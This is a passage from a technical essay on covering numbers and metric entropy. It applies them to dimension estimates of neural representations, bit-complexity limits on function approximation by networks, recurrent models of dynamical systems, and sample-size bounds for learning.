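Each new centre joins at a distance no greater than the last, because adding a centre never increases a sample's distance to its nearest centre. A single run therefore gives the greedy count at every resolution. It also takes little computation, since choosing 1,000 centres from 10,000 samples requires about 10 million distance calculations. But the guarantee is weak in high dimensions. According to the lecture notes, if N(ε) grows as (1/ε)^d, the count could be wrong by a factor of 2^d, which is about a million for d = 20. The error in the base-2 logarithm of the count is at most d bits.

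Balls centred on the representations of n sampled inputs always cover the sample, so the metric entropy estimated from it cannot exceed log₂ n. For 10,000 inputs the limit is 13.3 bits, whatever the network. The greedy count at resolution 2ε is still a lower bound on the full set's N(ε), because its centres are more than 2ε apart and no ball of radius ε can contain two of them. The sample alone gives no upper bound, because inputs outside it could have representations anywhere.

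Even on the circle, it takes about 2,000 random points on average to land at least once in each of 315 equal arcs. In 20 dimensions, if N(ε) grows as (1/ε)^20, the count rises from 1 to 1,800 while ε falls by only 31%. A sample of 1,800 points can't give a higher count, so at any finer resolution the set looks like isolated points. Halving ε multiplies N(ε) by 2^20, so measuring that growth would take at least a million samples.

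### Estimating only the dimension

Because of these difficulties, researchers usually estimate k and leave N(ε) alone. Kégl obtains it from the slope between two greedy packing numbers,

k ≈ −(log M(r₂) − log M(r₁)) / (log r₂ − log r₁),

averaged over random orderings of the samples. The packing numbers don't have to be right, as long as they are wrong by the same factor at both resolutions. The method of Raginsky and Lazebnik, in *Estimation of Intrinsic Dimensionality Using High-Rate Vector Quantization*, starts from the error of the best finite code for the data, and in a limiting case it reduces to an estimate from packing numbers.

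Kégl tried the packing method on 481 photographs of a hand turning a cup. Each had 64 × 64 pixels, so the sequence traces a curve in 4,096-dimensional space. The estimated dimension was between 1 and 2 at small scales and rose at slightly larger ones, probably because the curve bends sharply, as the coil does. On 5,000 random points in cubes of two to six dimensions, the estimates were generally too low, and the error grew with the dimension.

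Most studies of neural networks estimate dimension from distances to nearest neighbours instead. The TwoNN estimator divides the distance from a point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In k dimensions the volume of a ball grows as the k-th power of its radius, so if the points are evenly spread nearby, this ratio exceeds x with probability x^(−k). Its natural logarithm then averages 1/k, so the estimate of k is one divided by the observed average. In two dimensions, the average logarithm is 0.5 and the second neighbour is typically about 65% farther away than the first. In 20 dimensions it is only about 5% farther, so small disturbances to the points strongly affect the estimate. GRIDE, a generalisation of TwoNN, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th.

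Mabrok applied TwoNN to six language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,800 vectors per layer. The estimated dimension peaked at 19 to 22 in the middle layers, although the models' widths were 768 to 2,048. A related maximum-likelihood estimator gave peaks of 23 to 30. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates of 5 to 38 for widths of 768 to 4,096. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also finds a mid-layer peak, using samples of 10,000 sequences and models with more than 3,500 coordinates.

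In all these studies the dimension is far below the width, but the estimates depend heavily on the sample. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, recorded the last-token vectors of 10,000 passages in Qwen3-8B, an open model whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates. The estimated dimension was higher for passages ending in nouns than for those ending in prepositions. The sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and about 43 different prepositions. When each group had 25 words and 400 passages per word, the estimate was higher for prepositions.

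The number of passages per word in a sample determines what the estimate describes, because vectors for the same word tend to cluster together, at least until the last layers. With 400 passages per word, a point's 128 nearest neighbours can all belong to its own word, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. With only four, nearly all the neighbours must belong to other words, and the estimate describes the vocabulary. Osman and colleagues predicted that the switch would begin when the number of passages per word equals the number of neighbours, and they confirmed this for neighbourhoods of 16 to 512 points, with no adjustable constants. The original comparison had about 230 passages per preposition and four per noun on average, so by this rule it compared variation within words for prepositions with variation between words for nouns.

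Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, raise the deeper objection that the estimators do not track the true dimension at all. They prove that a Lipschitz map cannot increase the dimension of a set. Coverings suggest why, since the map enlarges the balls by at most a fixed factor, which does not change how fast the number of balls grows as ε shrinks towards zero. Yet in almost all published studies the estimates rise through the early layers. They rose in three language models that Schulte and Rügamer tested on 10,000 passages, and in an image classifier even when they analysed each class separately. They also argue that the true dimension in language models is zero at every layer, because token sequences form a discrete set. GPT-2, for instance, accepts at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so no layer can have more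 than about 2^16,000 distinct last-token vectors, and N(ε) eventually stops growing.

However, the theorem concerns the limit as ε goes to zero, and a sample can reveal structure only at some finite scale. For example, a flat strip 10 units long and 0.01 wide is practically a curve at ε = 0.1, where 51 balls cover it. A layer that stretches its width by a factor of 1,000 turns it into a square, which takes more than 3,000 balls of the same radius. Both shapes are two-dimensional, as the theorem requires, but the number of states distinguishable at ε = 0.1 has increased. A rising estimate can therefore reflect a real change in the representation, even though it can't be a change in dimension in the strict sense. This makes it safer to report N(ε) at a stated resolution than to report k.

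Dimension estimates can also rise simply because the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards one. If two neighbours at distances 1 and 1.5 both move 5 units farther away, the estimate from the average-logarithm formula rises from about 2.5 dimensions to 12.5. Schulte and Rügamer found that distances grew this way in the early layers of the language models. They also found that the estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions.

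Even a correct dimension k doesn't determine the covering number, which also depends on volume. A circle of radius 1,000 has the same dimension as one of radius 10 but needs 100 times as many balls to cover it. The dimension does determine how fast the count grows as ε shrinks, which is why some theories of scaling laws use it to predict how quickly error falls as models grow.

### Summaries based on variance or similarity

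The coding rate keeps the resolution but replaces the shape of the set with its variances. If Z is the matrix whose n columns are the activations, with their mean subtracted, and d is the width, the rate is

½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) ZZᵀ) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + dλ_i/ε²),

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. It approximates the number of bits per vector needed to encode Gaussian data with these variances at a mean squared error of ε². Apart from the added 1, each term is the Gaussian rate ½ log₂(λ/θ) with θ = ε²/d, an equal share of the error for every coordinate.

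The circle has variance 50 in two directions and none in the rest, so at ε = 0.1 its coding rate is 21.9 bits, while its metric entropy is 8.3 bits. Part of the excess comes from the formula giving a thin circle the same rate as a cloud that fills the plane with the same variances. The rest comes from the width, d. If we drop the 766 empty coordinates, so that d = 2, the rate falls to 13.3 bits, though the set hasn't changed. The coding rate can also be too low, because a few activations far from all the others barely affect the variances, but each may need a ball of its own.

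The effective rank also doesn't depend on a resolution. To compute it, we divide each singular value of Z by their sum to get proportions q_i, then take exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i). This equals r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Some researchers instead use the eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values, and so give weak directions less weight. For the coil, the two versions give 2.42 and 2.04. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, use effective rank to track whether representations collapse during continual learning, and report that collapse and forgetting are strongly related. The effective rank counts directions rather than distinguishable states, so it doesn't change if we shrink a set of activations until a single ball contains it.

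Metric-space magnitude is closer to a covering number. For points x₁, …, x_n, it is the sum of all the entries in the inverse of the matrix of similarities exp(−t·ρ(x_i, x_j)), where t acts as 1/ε. Two points at distance D have magnitude 2/(1 + e^(−tD)), which rises smoothly from 1 to 2 as t grows and they become distinguishable. A line segment of length L has magnitude 1 + tL/2. When t = 1/ε and L/(2ε) is a whole number, this is one more than the segment's covering number. Unlike a covering, magnitude doesn't guarantee that every point lies within ε of a centre. Computing it also requires inverting an n × n matrix, and it tends to n as t grows, so the number of samples limits it in the same way.

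| Measure | Circle | Coil | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering number, ε = 0.1 | 315 (8.3 bits) | about 1,600 (10.6 bits) | how often inputs fall in each ball |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 1 | volume |
| Coding rate, ε = 0.1 | 21.9 bits | 35.1 bits | curvature and rare outliers |
| Effective rank | 2 | 2.4 | resolution, overall size and curvature |
| Magnitude, t = 10, dense sample | about 314 | about 1,600 | a guaranteed error |

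### Counting electromagnetic fields

For some physical systems, theory gives the set of representations in advance, so one can check the counts. Migliore studies the fields that an antenna or scattering object can produce when an engineer adjusts a few controls, and the autoencoders that learn to compress those fields. An autoencoder's encoder reduces each field to a few numbers, called latent coordinates, and its decoder rebuilds the field from them. Migliore defines ε-capacity as log₂ M(2ε) instead of log₂ M(ε), so that balls of radius ε around the chosen fields don't overlap.

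One example is a row of n antenna elements that steers a beam by a single angle. The possible fields form a curve, so k = 1 for any n. If the signal strength at each element is fixed, the length of the curve grows as n^(3/2), so doubling the row adds about 1.5 bits. One bit comes from the narrower beams, since more of them are distinguishable, and the other half bit comes from the field being stronger relative to the noise. If the total power is fixed instead, doubling the row adds only the one bit from narrower beams.

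Migliore tested the volume law on the waves that an elliptical cylinder scatters when a beam strikes it from different angles. For each cylinder size, the scattered fields form a curve as the angle varies. Plotting the number of fields at least ε apart against 1/ε on logarithmic axes gave lines of slope 1, which were higher for longer curves. TwoNN estimates of the dimension were between 0.98 and 1.01 for all eight sizes. As theory predicts, the law failed for the smallest cylinder at coarse resolutions. Beams from mirror-image directions produce nearly identical fields for that cylinder, so the curve almost folds onto itself. One ball then covered both halves, and the count fell below the prediction from length.

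The autoencoders sometimes needed more latent coordinates than the intrinsic dimension. A closed curve has dimension 1, but a continuous encoder with only one coordinate always gives some distant fields the same value. For an antenna array whose fields form a closed loop, the autoencoders needed two coordinates, as predicted. For a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut, three coordinates are enough in principle, but the trained networks needed four to reach the target accuracy.

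The volume also affects how sensitive the decoder must be. Migliore measures a decoder's sensitivity as its Lipschitz constant times the diameter of the set of latent codes, a product that doesn't change when the codes are rescaled. With one latent coordinate, the decoder's outputs form a curve no longer than its sensitivity. If that curve must stay very close to the whole of an open arc of fields, it can't be much shorter than the arc, so the sensitivity must be at least about the arc's length. Migliore trained 116 autoencoders on the steered array over a narrow range of angles, where the fields form such an arc, and recorded the least sensitive decoder that was accurate enough at each size.

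| Antenna elements | Length of the arc | Lowest measured sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.68 | 1.76 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 4.87 | 5.17 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 13.87 | 16.00 | 1.15 |
| 32 | 39.29 | 61.67 | 1.57 |

The arc's length sets a lower bound. Training came close to this bound for small arrays but ended further from it for larger ones. With 64 elements, only one of 28 training runs reached the required accuracy, although the set of fields was still one-dimensional.

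## How many bits a model needs to represent a class of functions

The covering number of a set of representations, measured on the network's activations, is the number of states that the network can distinguish after training. The covering number of a set of functions similarly limits what the network could compute after any amount of training.

### The encoding bound

Once we fix the architecture and the program that runs it, a model that occupies m bits can compute at most 2^m functions. Its worst-case error on a class of functions therefore cannot be less than the class's entropy number, the smallest radius at which 2^m balls cover the class. This bound doesn't depend on training, so unlimited data and a perfect optimiser would not lower it.

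As counted earlier, it takes 1/ε − 1 bits to represent, with worst-case error ε, the Lipschitz functions on [0,1] that start at zero, so the smallest possible worst-case error with m bits is 1/(m + 1).

With more variables, the earlier argument about bumps on small cubes gives an explicit bound. It applies to the functions on [0,1]^d whose values at any two inputs differ by at most the largest coordinate difference between the inputs. On n^d small cubes of side 1/n, the bumps can be pyramids with a height or depth of 1/(2n), which gives 2^(n^d) functions that are pairwise 1/n apart. If m is less than n^d, two of these functions must share a file, so the model's error on at least one of them is at least 1/(2n).

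For d = 10 and n = 10, n^d is 10^10 bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. Any model with fewer bits has an error of at least 0.05 on some function in the class. Getting the error below 0.025 on every function takes at least 20^10 bits, or 1.28 terabytes.

If the functions have d inputs and r bounded derivatives, their metric entropy is of order (1/ε)^(d/r), so the worst-case error of a model with m bits cannot fall faster than m^(−r/d). The exponent is the same for mean-square error. With r = 2 and d = 100, doubling the number of bits lowers this limit by only 1.4%. Enlarging an image classifier would be nearly useless if it had to represent every such function of 100 pixels. Since larger networks perform noticeably better, the functions they have to learn probably form a much smaller class, or the networks only have to be accurate on a small part of the input space.

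### Three parameters for every continuous function

Approximation theorists usually measure a method by its number of parameters, N, and not by bits. The three-parameter family mentioned earlier shows how badly this can go wrong. Mao and Xu write it as

θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down to a whole number. To see why it comes arbitrarily close to any continuous function f on [0,1], let θ₃ be a large whole number K. Then ⌊θ₃x⌋ takes the values 0, 1, …, K − 1 on K equal intervals (and K at the single point x = 1). The inner cosine turns these into cos 0, cos 1, cos 2 and so on, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others.

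Multiplying by θ₂ turns each of these numbers into an angle. As θ₂ increases, the angles move around the circle at unrelated speeds. By a theorem of Kronecker, they eventually come as close as we like to any chosen combination of positions. The outer cosine can therefore take nearly any values between −1 and 1 on all K intervals at once, and θ₁ scales them to the range of f. The result is a step function that approximates f, with narrower steps for larger K.

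The information about f is in the digits of θ₂. Suppose there are 100 angles and each must land in a particular hundredth of the circle. Over a long enough range, about 10^(−200) of the values of θ₂ meet all 100 conditions, so the first suitable value typically has about 200 digits. The encoding bound shows that no other way of choosing the parameters could avoid the need for so many digits. For the Lipschitz functions above, an error of 0.001 requires 999 bits, or 333 for each of the three parameters. With only 32 bits per parameter, the error on some function is at least 1/97.

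Mao and Xu add that Kolmogorov's superposition theorem extends the trick to any number of variables, again with a fixed number of parameters. If we measured difficulty by the number of parameters alone, no class of continuous functions would be hard to approximate.

### Deep networks and the doubled exponent

For functions of d variables with r derivatives, classical methods such as polynomials reach an error of order N^(−r/d) with N parameters. Dmitry Yarotsky and later authors showed that deep ReLU networks of fixed width, which replace negative values with zero between layers, reach N^(−2r/d). With r = 2, d = 10 and constants ignored, an error of 0.01 requires 10^10 parameters with classical methods but only 10^5 with a deep network.

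Depth can make a network smaller by letting it reuse a simple function many times. Elbrächter and colleagues describe a "hat" function that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Three ReLU units can compute it. Each time the function is applied to its own output, the number of peaks doubles, so a network with 20 hidden layers and fewer than 240 parameters can produce 524,288 peaks. A network with one hidden layer would need over a million units to do the same, because each unit adds at most one bend to the graph.

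Each repetition also doubles a number and folds it back into [0,1], so the network can extract the number's next binary digit. A deep network can therefore store many bits in one weight and recover them layer by layer. *Neural Network Approximation* (DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, 2020) describes the network's output as tracing a surface that partly fills the space of functions as the parameters vary. This lowers the error for a given number of parameters but makes the approximation less numerically stable.

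Mao and Xu convert parameters into bits by working out how precisely each one must be stored. Suppose that the parameters lie between −A and A, and that changing each by at most δ changes the function by at most Λδ. Each parameter then needs about log₂(AΛ/e) bits to keep the rounding error below e. For polynomials, A is 1 and Λ grows no faster than the number of coefficients, N. Each coefficient therefore needs about (1 + r/d)·log₂ N bits, so the total number of bits exceeds N by only a logarithmic factor. For example, a million coefficients with r = 2 and d = 10 need about 24 bits each.

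For the deep networks, the number of layers is proportional to N, and a small change in an early weight can grow at every later layer. The construction that Mao and Xu analyse also allows weights as large as 2^(CN), for some constant C. The depth and the large weights together make log₂ Λ of order N², so each parameter gets about N² bits and the whole network about N³. In terms of the total number of bits m, the error N^(−2r/d) becomes m^(−2r/(3d)), which is worse than the classical rate.

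That figure may be too pessimistic. Mao and Xu point out that the construction may not need such large weights. If the weights could stay below a fixed size, the same calculation would give about N bits per parameter and N² in total. The network would then match the encoding bound up to a constant, because N^(−2r/d) equals (N²)^(−r/d).

No construction can do better than that. In the example with an error of 0.01, the 10^5 weights still have to hold about 10^10 bits, or 100,000 bits each. At 16 bits per weight, the network holds only 1.6 million bits, and the lower bound on its error is about 0.057.

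| Method | Functions | Error with N parameters | Error achieved with m bits | Limit for m bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | r derivatives | N^(−r/d) | (m/log m)^(−r/d) | m^(−r/d) |
| Sparse grids | bounded mixed derivatives | about N^(−2) | about m^(−2) | m^(−2) |
| Shallow ReLU networks | averages of ReLU units | N^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) | (m/log m)^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) | m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) |
| Deep ReLU networks | r derivatives | N^(−2r/d) | m^(−2r/(3d)) | m^(−r/d) |

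The table follows Mao and Xu, with constants omitted and "about" covering further logarithmic factors.

### The curse of dimensionality

The "curse of dimensionality" is the rapid growth in the number of parameters a method needs as the dimension d increases. Shallow networks, which have one hidden layer, are often said to escape it because their exponent in the table never falls below 1/2. This rate applies to the Barron class, which consists of weighted averages of single ReLU units and limits of such averages. Mao and Xu observe that this class is small. Its entropy numbers fall as fast as those of functions with (d + 3)/2 derivatives, which is between 51 and 52 when d = 100. Sparse grids, which combine coarse and fine grids economically, also have a rate that hardly depends on dimension. They require bounds on derivatives taken up to twice in every variable at once, and the class of functions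 that meet these bounds has entropy close to that of functions with 2d derivatives.

Mao and Xu conclude that the real obstacle to approximation is a "curse of bit complexity". A class is hard to approximate if its metric entropy is large, however many variables its functions have. Networks do well in high dimensions when the target class has low entropy.

The choice of method matters more than this suggests, though the point about the limit is right. Two classes with the same entropy can suit different methods. A single ReLU unit belongs to the Barron class, but its sharp bend makes it hard to approximate with polynomials. For a closely related class, Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that combinations of N functions fixed in advance cannot achieve an error much smaller than N^(−1/d). A shallow network does far better because its units can be adapted to the target. The old problem also remains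 under the new name, since the entropy itself grows exponentially with d if r stays fixed.

### Rounding the weights of a network

So far the covering numbers have been those of the target functions. The functions that a network can compute also form a class, and we can cover it by rounding the weights. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024) does this for networks with inputs in [0,1]^d, L layers, width at most W, and weights and biases between −B and B, where B is at least 1.

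Each unit adds at most W products of a weight and an activation, plus a bias. The activations can therefore grow by a factor of at most (W + 1)B per layer. Now change every weight and bias by at most δ. A unit's output changes because its own weights have moved and because the activations it receives have moved. Adding up both effects through all the layers shows that the network's output changes by at most

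L(W + 1)^L B^(L−1) δ.

If we round each weight towards zero to a multiple of 2^(−b), then δ is at most 2^(−b). We choose b large enough to make the bound at most ε, and the rounded networks become the centres of a covering. Each weight has at most 2^(b+1)B + 1 possible values, and there are at most LW(W + 1) weights and biases. The metric entropy is therefore at most about

LW² · [L·log₂((W + 1)B) + log₂(L/ε)],

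which is the number of weights times a logarithm.

For ten layers of width 100, with B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the calculation gives b = 77 and about 78 bits per weight. The network has at most 101,000 weights and biases, so the total is at most about 7.9 million bits. Halving ε adds one bit per weight. About 67 of the 78 bits come from the factor (W + 1)^L, which allows for rounding error that grows as fast as possible at every layer.

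Earlier papers derived upper bounds in this way. Ou and Bölcskei also prove a lower bound that matches up to a constant factor, for widths and depths of at least 60. They use functions of one variable whose graphs are zigzags. The number of corners is proportional to W²L, and the heights of the corners are chosen independently. About half of the layers build the zigzag, and the rest magnify it. The depth appears inside the logarithm because this magnification can make the outputs enormous compared with ε.

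The worst case therefore applies to the class as a whole, but not necessarily to a particular trained network. If the network's layers don't amplify small errors, the number of bits per weight can be much closer to log₂(1/ε), as in the earlier estimate for stable models.

The upper bound also shows that deep networks cannot exceed the doubled exponent. At fixed width and with bounded weights, L is proportional to N, so the entropy is at most of order N² unless ε is extremely small. The error on functions with r derivatives therefore cannot fall faster than (N²)^(−r/d) = N^(−2r/d).

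### When networks reach the entropy limit

Under some restrictions, counting parameters is nearly as good as counting bits. Elbrächter and colleagues consider networks with P nonzero weights, where depth grows no faster than a power of log P and the magnitude of the weights grows no faster than a power of P. Under these conditions, rounding errors grow slowly enough that each weight needs only a power of log P bits.

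A sparse network's file must also record which units are connected. A network with a million nonzero weights has at most two million units, so identifying the unit at the end of a connection takes 21 bits. The file's total length in bits is P times a power of log P, where P is the number of nonzero weights, so the encoding bound applies to P almost unchanged. If a class has metric entropy of order (1/ε)^(1/γ), the error of such networks cannot fall faster than P^(−γ), apart from logarithmic factors. For functions with r derivatives, γ is r/d. The error of the networks with the doubled exponent can fall faster because their depth grows in proportion to N.

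To show that networks can reach the limit, Elbrächter and colleagues start from "dictionaries", which are fixed lists of functions whose weighted sums approximate other functions. One example is a list of wavelets, which are short oscillations of different widths and locations. The theory allows a sum of P terms to use only entries whose positions in the list are below some fixed power of P, and it limits the coefficients in the same way. Without the limit on positions, a list that comes arbitrarily close to every function could approximate any of them with a single entry, but writing down that entry's position may take any number of bits.

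Suppose that a dictionary reaches the entropy limit for some class under these rules, and that a small network can approximate each entry. A larger network can then compute a weighted sum of P small ones. If the size of each small network grows only as a power of the logarithms of the required precision and of the entry's position in the dictionary, the larger network has P times a power of log P weights, so it reaches the same exponent as the dictionary.

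The simplest wavelet, the Haar function, equals 1 on the first half of an interval and −1 on the second. A ReLU network can't produce a jump, but it can approximate a Haar function at any scale and position with 18 weights by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. Haar functions achieve the optimal exponent, γ = 1, for functions of bounded variation. Sine waves do not, although they are optimal for functions whose derivatives have a bounded mean square. For images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, the optimal dictionary consists of curvelets, which are elongated waves that can line up with an edge. Elbrächter and colleagues show that ReLU networks match the optimal exponent in all of these cases, which otherwise require several specialised dictionaries.

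However, these proofs show only that suitable weights exist. They place no limits on the data or the learning algorithm, so gradient-based training may not find those weights. The exponent also omits constants and logarithmic factors, which can matter a great deal at practical sizes.

### Systems with fading memory

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in a vector called the hidden state. It computes a map from input sequences to output sequences, and such maps also have covering numbers. Hutter, Gül and Bölcskei (2021), in *Metric Entropy Limits on Recurrent Neural Network Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems*, study systems of the form

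y[t] = k[0]x[t] + k[1]x[t − 1] + k[2]x[t − 2] + …,

where the size of k[t] is at most a·e^(−bt). The number k[t] is the weight given to an input from t steps ago, so b is the rate at which the system forgets. The distance between two systems is the largest difference between their outputs over all inputs whose squares add up to 1, measured as the root of the summed squares.

The metric entropy of this class is of order

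(1/b)·(log(a/ε))².

One logarithm comes from the length of the memory and the other from the precision of each weight. Inputs older than about (1/b)·ln(a/ε) steps have weights below ε. The weight on a more recent input, t steps old, needs about log₂(a·e^(−bt)/ε) bits, so the number of bits falls steadily from log₂(a/ε) to zero as t increases. With a = 1, b = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the memory lasts about 46 steps, the weight on the most recent input takes 6.6 bits, and the total is roughly 153 bits. Doubling the decay rate b halves the total. Analytic functions of one variable, whose coefficients also shrink exponentially, have the same order of entropy.

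Hutter and colleagues build a recurrent network that attains this order. Its hidden state holds the most recent inputs and shifts them down one place at each step, discarding the oldest. The output is a sum of these inputs weighted by rounded values of k[0], k[1] and so on. Splitting the permitted error equally between the discarded inputs and the rounding requires a hidden state of 76 numbers in the example. Only the rounded weights take up bits, since the rest of the network is the same for every system. Hutter, Allard and Bölcskei (2022), in *Metric entropy of causal, discrete-time LTI systems*, later gave an elementary proof of the entropy formula that also corrected a constant in the earlier result on recurrent networks.

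Nonlinear systems can respond to combinations of past inputs, so the class is far larger. As with functions on a cube, describing a Lipschitz function of the input history takes roughly as many bits as there are balls in a covering of the possible histories. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and their influence fades at the same rate as before, that covering takes about 2^153 balls, so describing a nonlinear system takes roughly 2^153 bits, compared with 153 for a linear one.

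This entropy grows faster than any power of 1/ε, so a single exponent can't describe it. *Metric-Entropy Limits on the Approximation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Pan, Hutter and Bölcskei, 2024) instead uses three quantities, called order, type and generalised dimension. It calculates them for Lipschitz systems whose memory fades exponentially or polynomially, and proves that recurrent networks attain the optimal values in both cases. Faster forgetting reduces the number of bits needed far more here than in the linear case. By the same rough count, doubling b from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces 2^153 bits to about 2^77.

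## Covering numbers and the amount of data needed to learn

A model with enough bits to represent a function may still fail to learn it, because it trains on only finitely many examples. Learning theorists often discuss this problem in terms of the "capacity" of a class of functions. The larger the capacity, the more examples it takes before a function's error on the training data predicts its error on new data. Metric entropy gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed.

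### From one function to a whole class

Suppose n training examples come independently from the same source as future data, and a function's error on each example is between 0 and 1. The training error is the average over the n examples, and the true error is the expected error on a new one. If we choose a single function before seeing the data, the probability that these two errors differ by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. With n = 10,000 and t = 0.02, this bound is about 0.0007.

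However, training picks a function after seeing the data and favours functions that happen to do well on the sample. We therefore need a guarantee that holds for every function in the class at once. If the class has N members, the probability that at least one breaks the bound is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, 2N·e^(−2nt²). Doubling N adds one bit to the metric entropy, and ln 2/(2t²) more examples are enough to keep the same guarantee. At t = 0.02, this is about 866 examples per bit.

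For an infinite class, we apply this argument to the centres of a covering, or ε-net. Let the distance between two functions be the largest difference between their outputs, and suppose that the error changes no faster than the output. Replacing a function by the nearest centre then changes its training error by at most ε and its true error by at most ε. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

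|true error − training error| ≤ 2ε + √((ln N(ε) + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

The first term accounts for the error from rounding and the second for the error from sampling. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) outlines the same proof for a covering of a model's weights. In that version the rounding term is 2L times the radius, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the weights.

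The Lipschitz functions on [0,1] that start at zero have a metric entropy of 1/ε − 1 bits. Let the error be the absolute difference between prediction and target, capped at 1, and let n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01.

| Resolution ε | Metric entropy | Rounding | Sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 bits | 0.200 | 0.024 | 0.224 |
| 0.0125 | 79 bits | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.080 |
| 0.001 | 999 bits | 0.002 | 0.187 | 0.189 |

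All three totals are valid bounds, so we can use the smallest. The best ε and the resulting bound both shrink as n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many examples.

### Dudley's integral

Using a single resolution makes the bound looser than necessary. Two neighbouring centres of a fine covering make nearly the same predictions, so their training errors nearly always differ from their true errors by about the same amount. Summing the probabilities of large differences therefore counts nearly the same event twice. Chaining avoids this by using coverings at many resolutions. It bounds the Rademacher complexity, which is the average over random signs σ₁, …, σ_n of the largest value of (1/n)Σσ_i f(x_i) that any f in the class achieves. The largest amount by which true error exceeds training error is, on average, at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the errors.

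*Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) describes the method. We approximate each function by a centre from a covering of radius 1/2, then by one of radius 1/4, and so on. The centres at radii 2ε and ε are at most 3ε apart, and there are at most N(ε)² such pairs. By Massart's lemma, K vectors with root-mean-square size at most r have a Rademacher complexity of at most r√(2 ln K/n), so this step contributes at most 6ε√(ln N(ε)/n). Fine steps have many possible pairs, but each step is short. If every function is within 1 of zero and the chain stops at a small radius 2α, adding up the steps gives

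Rademacher complexity ≤ 2α + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε, with ε running from α to 1/2.

This is Dudley's entropy integral bound, and *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof of a version of it. For the Lipschitz functions, √(ln N(ε)) grows only as ε^(−1/2), so the integral stays finite as α goes to zero and the bound falls as n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−1/3). With the constants above, however, the bound on the expected gap is about 28/√n, or 0.28 for 10,000 examples, and it is smaller than the single-resolution bound only beyond roughly 20 million examples.

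If the metric entropy is of order (1/ε)^(d/s), the n^(−1/2) rate holds as long as d/s is less than 2. When d/s is greater than 2, the finest steps dominate and the rate becomes n^(−s/d). With ten variables (d = 10) and one derivative (s = 1), halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many examples.

Dudley's integral needs only the distances between functions at the n sampled inputs. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) accordingly describes the covering number as the number of representative predictors needed to approximate the class on the sample. Approximating the class on all inputs can take far more. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) point out in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* that a class of narrow bumps can have small Rademacher complexity and arbitrarily large metric entropy. For example, if infinitely many bumps of height 1 lie on separate intervals, any two are 1 apart, so N(0.4)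 is infinite. But each input lies under at most one bump, which keeps the Rademacher complexity below 1/√n. All the bumps that miss the n sampled inputs count as the same function on that sample.

Rademacher complexity bounds the gap between training and true error, while metric entropy, as Nakhleh and Nowak explain, helps determine how accurately any method can reconstruct an unknown function from noisy observations. In the bumps example, a sample with no points on the correct bump doesn't reveal which bump is correct.

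Rademacher complexity isn't always the best guide to learning either, because extreme values in the data can make it very large. For squared error over convex classes, Bartl and Mendelson (2025), in *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?*, construct a learning procedure whose error depends instead on a Gaussian process determined by the distances between functions. The learner has to know those distances to within a constant factor.

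### Baxter's shared representations

Many tasks can share one encoder, which turns inputs into representations, while each task has its own small "head" that turns representations into answers. Baxter used covering numbers to work out how much data this sharing saves (*Learning Internal Representations*, COLT 1995).

Baxter measures the distance between two encoders by finding, for each example, the largest difference in loss that any single head could produce between them, then averaging over the data. The ε-capacity of the class of encoders, C(F), is the largest covering number under this distance across all data distributions. C(G) is the corresponding number for heads. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov use "ε-capacity" differently, for the logarithm of a packing number.

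With n tasks, a joint covering needs at most C(G)^n·C(F) members, since each task has its own head but all share the encoder. Its logarithm is n·ln C(G) + ln C(F). There are m examples for each task, or nm in total, so dividing by n gives the requirement for each task:

m ≥ K·[ln C(G) + (1/n)·ln(4C(F)/δ)],

where K depends on the required accuracy and the range of the loss. The tasks split the cost of the encoder between them.

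For networks with bounded Lipschitz constants, the logarithm of the covering number is roughly proportional to the number of weights. If a shared encoder has a million weights and each task's head has a thousand, the number of examples needed to learn one task alone is proportional to 1,001,000. When a thousand tasks are learned together, each needs only 2,000 on the same scale, so learning all of them takes about twice as many examples as learning one.

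Making the encoder good for new tasks is harder, because the training tasks are then only a sample of the possible tasks. Baxter's bound requires on the order of ln C(F) tasks, which is roughly a million for this encoder. Each new task then needs only enough examples to learn its head. Baxter's (1994) thesis, *Learning Internal Representations*, suggests handwritten kanji as a test, since there are thousands of characters to learn from and enough left over to use as new tasks.

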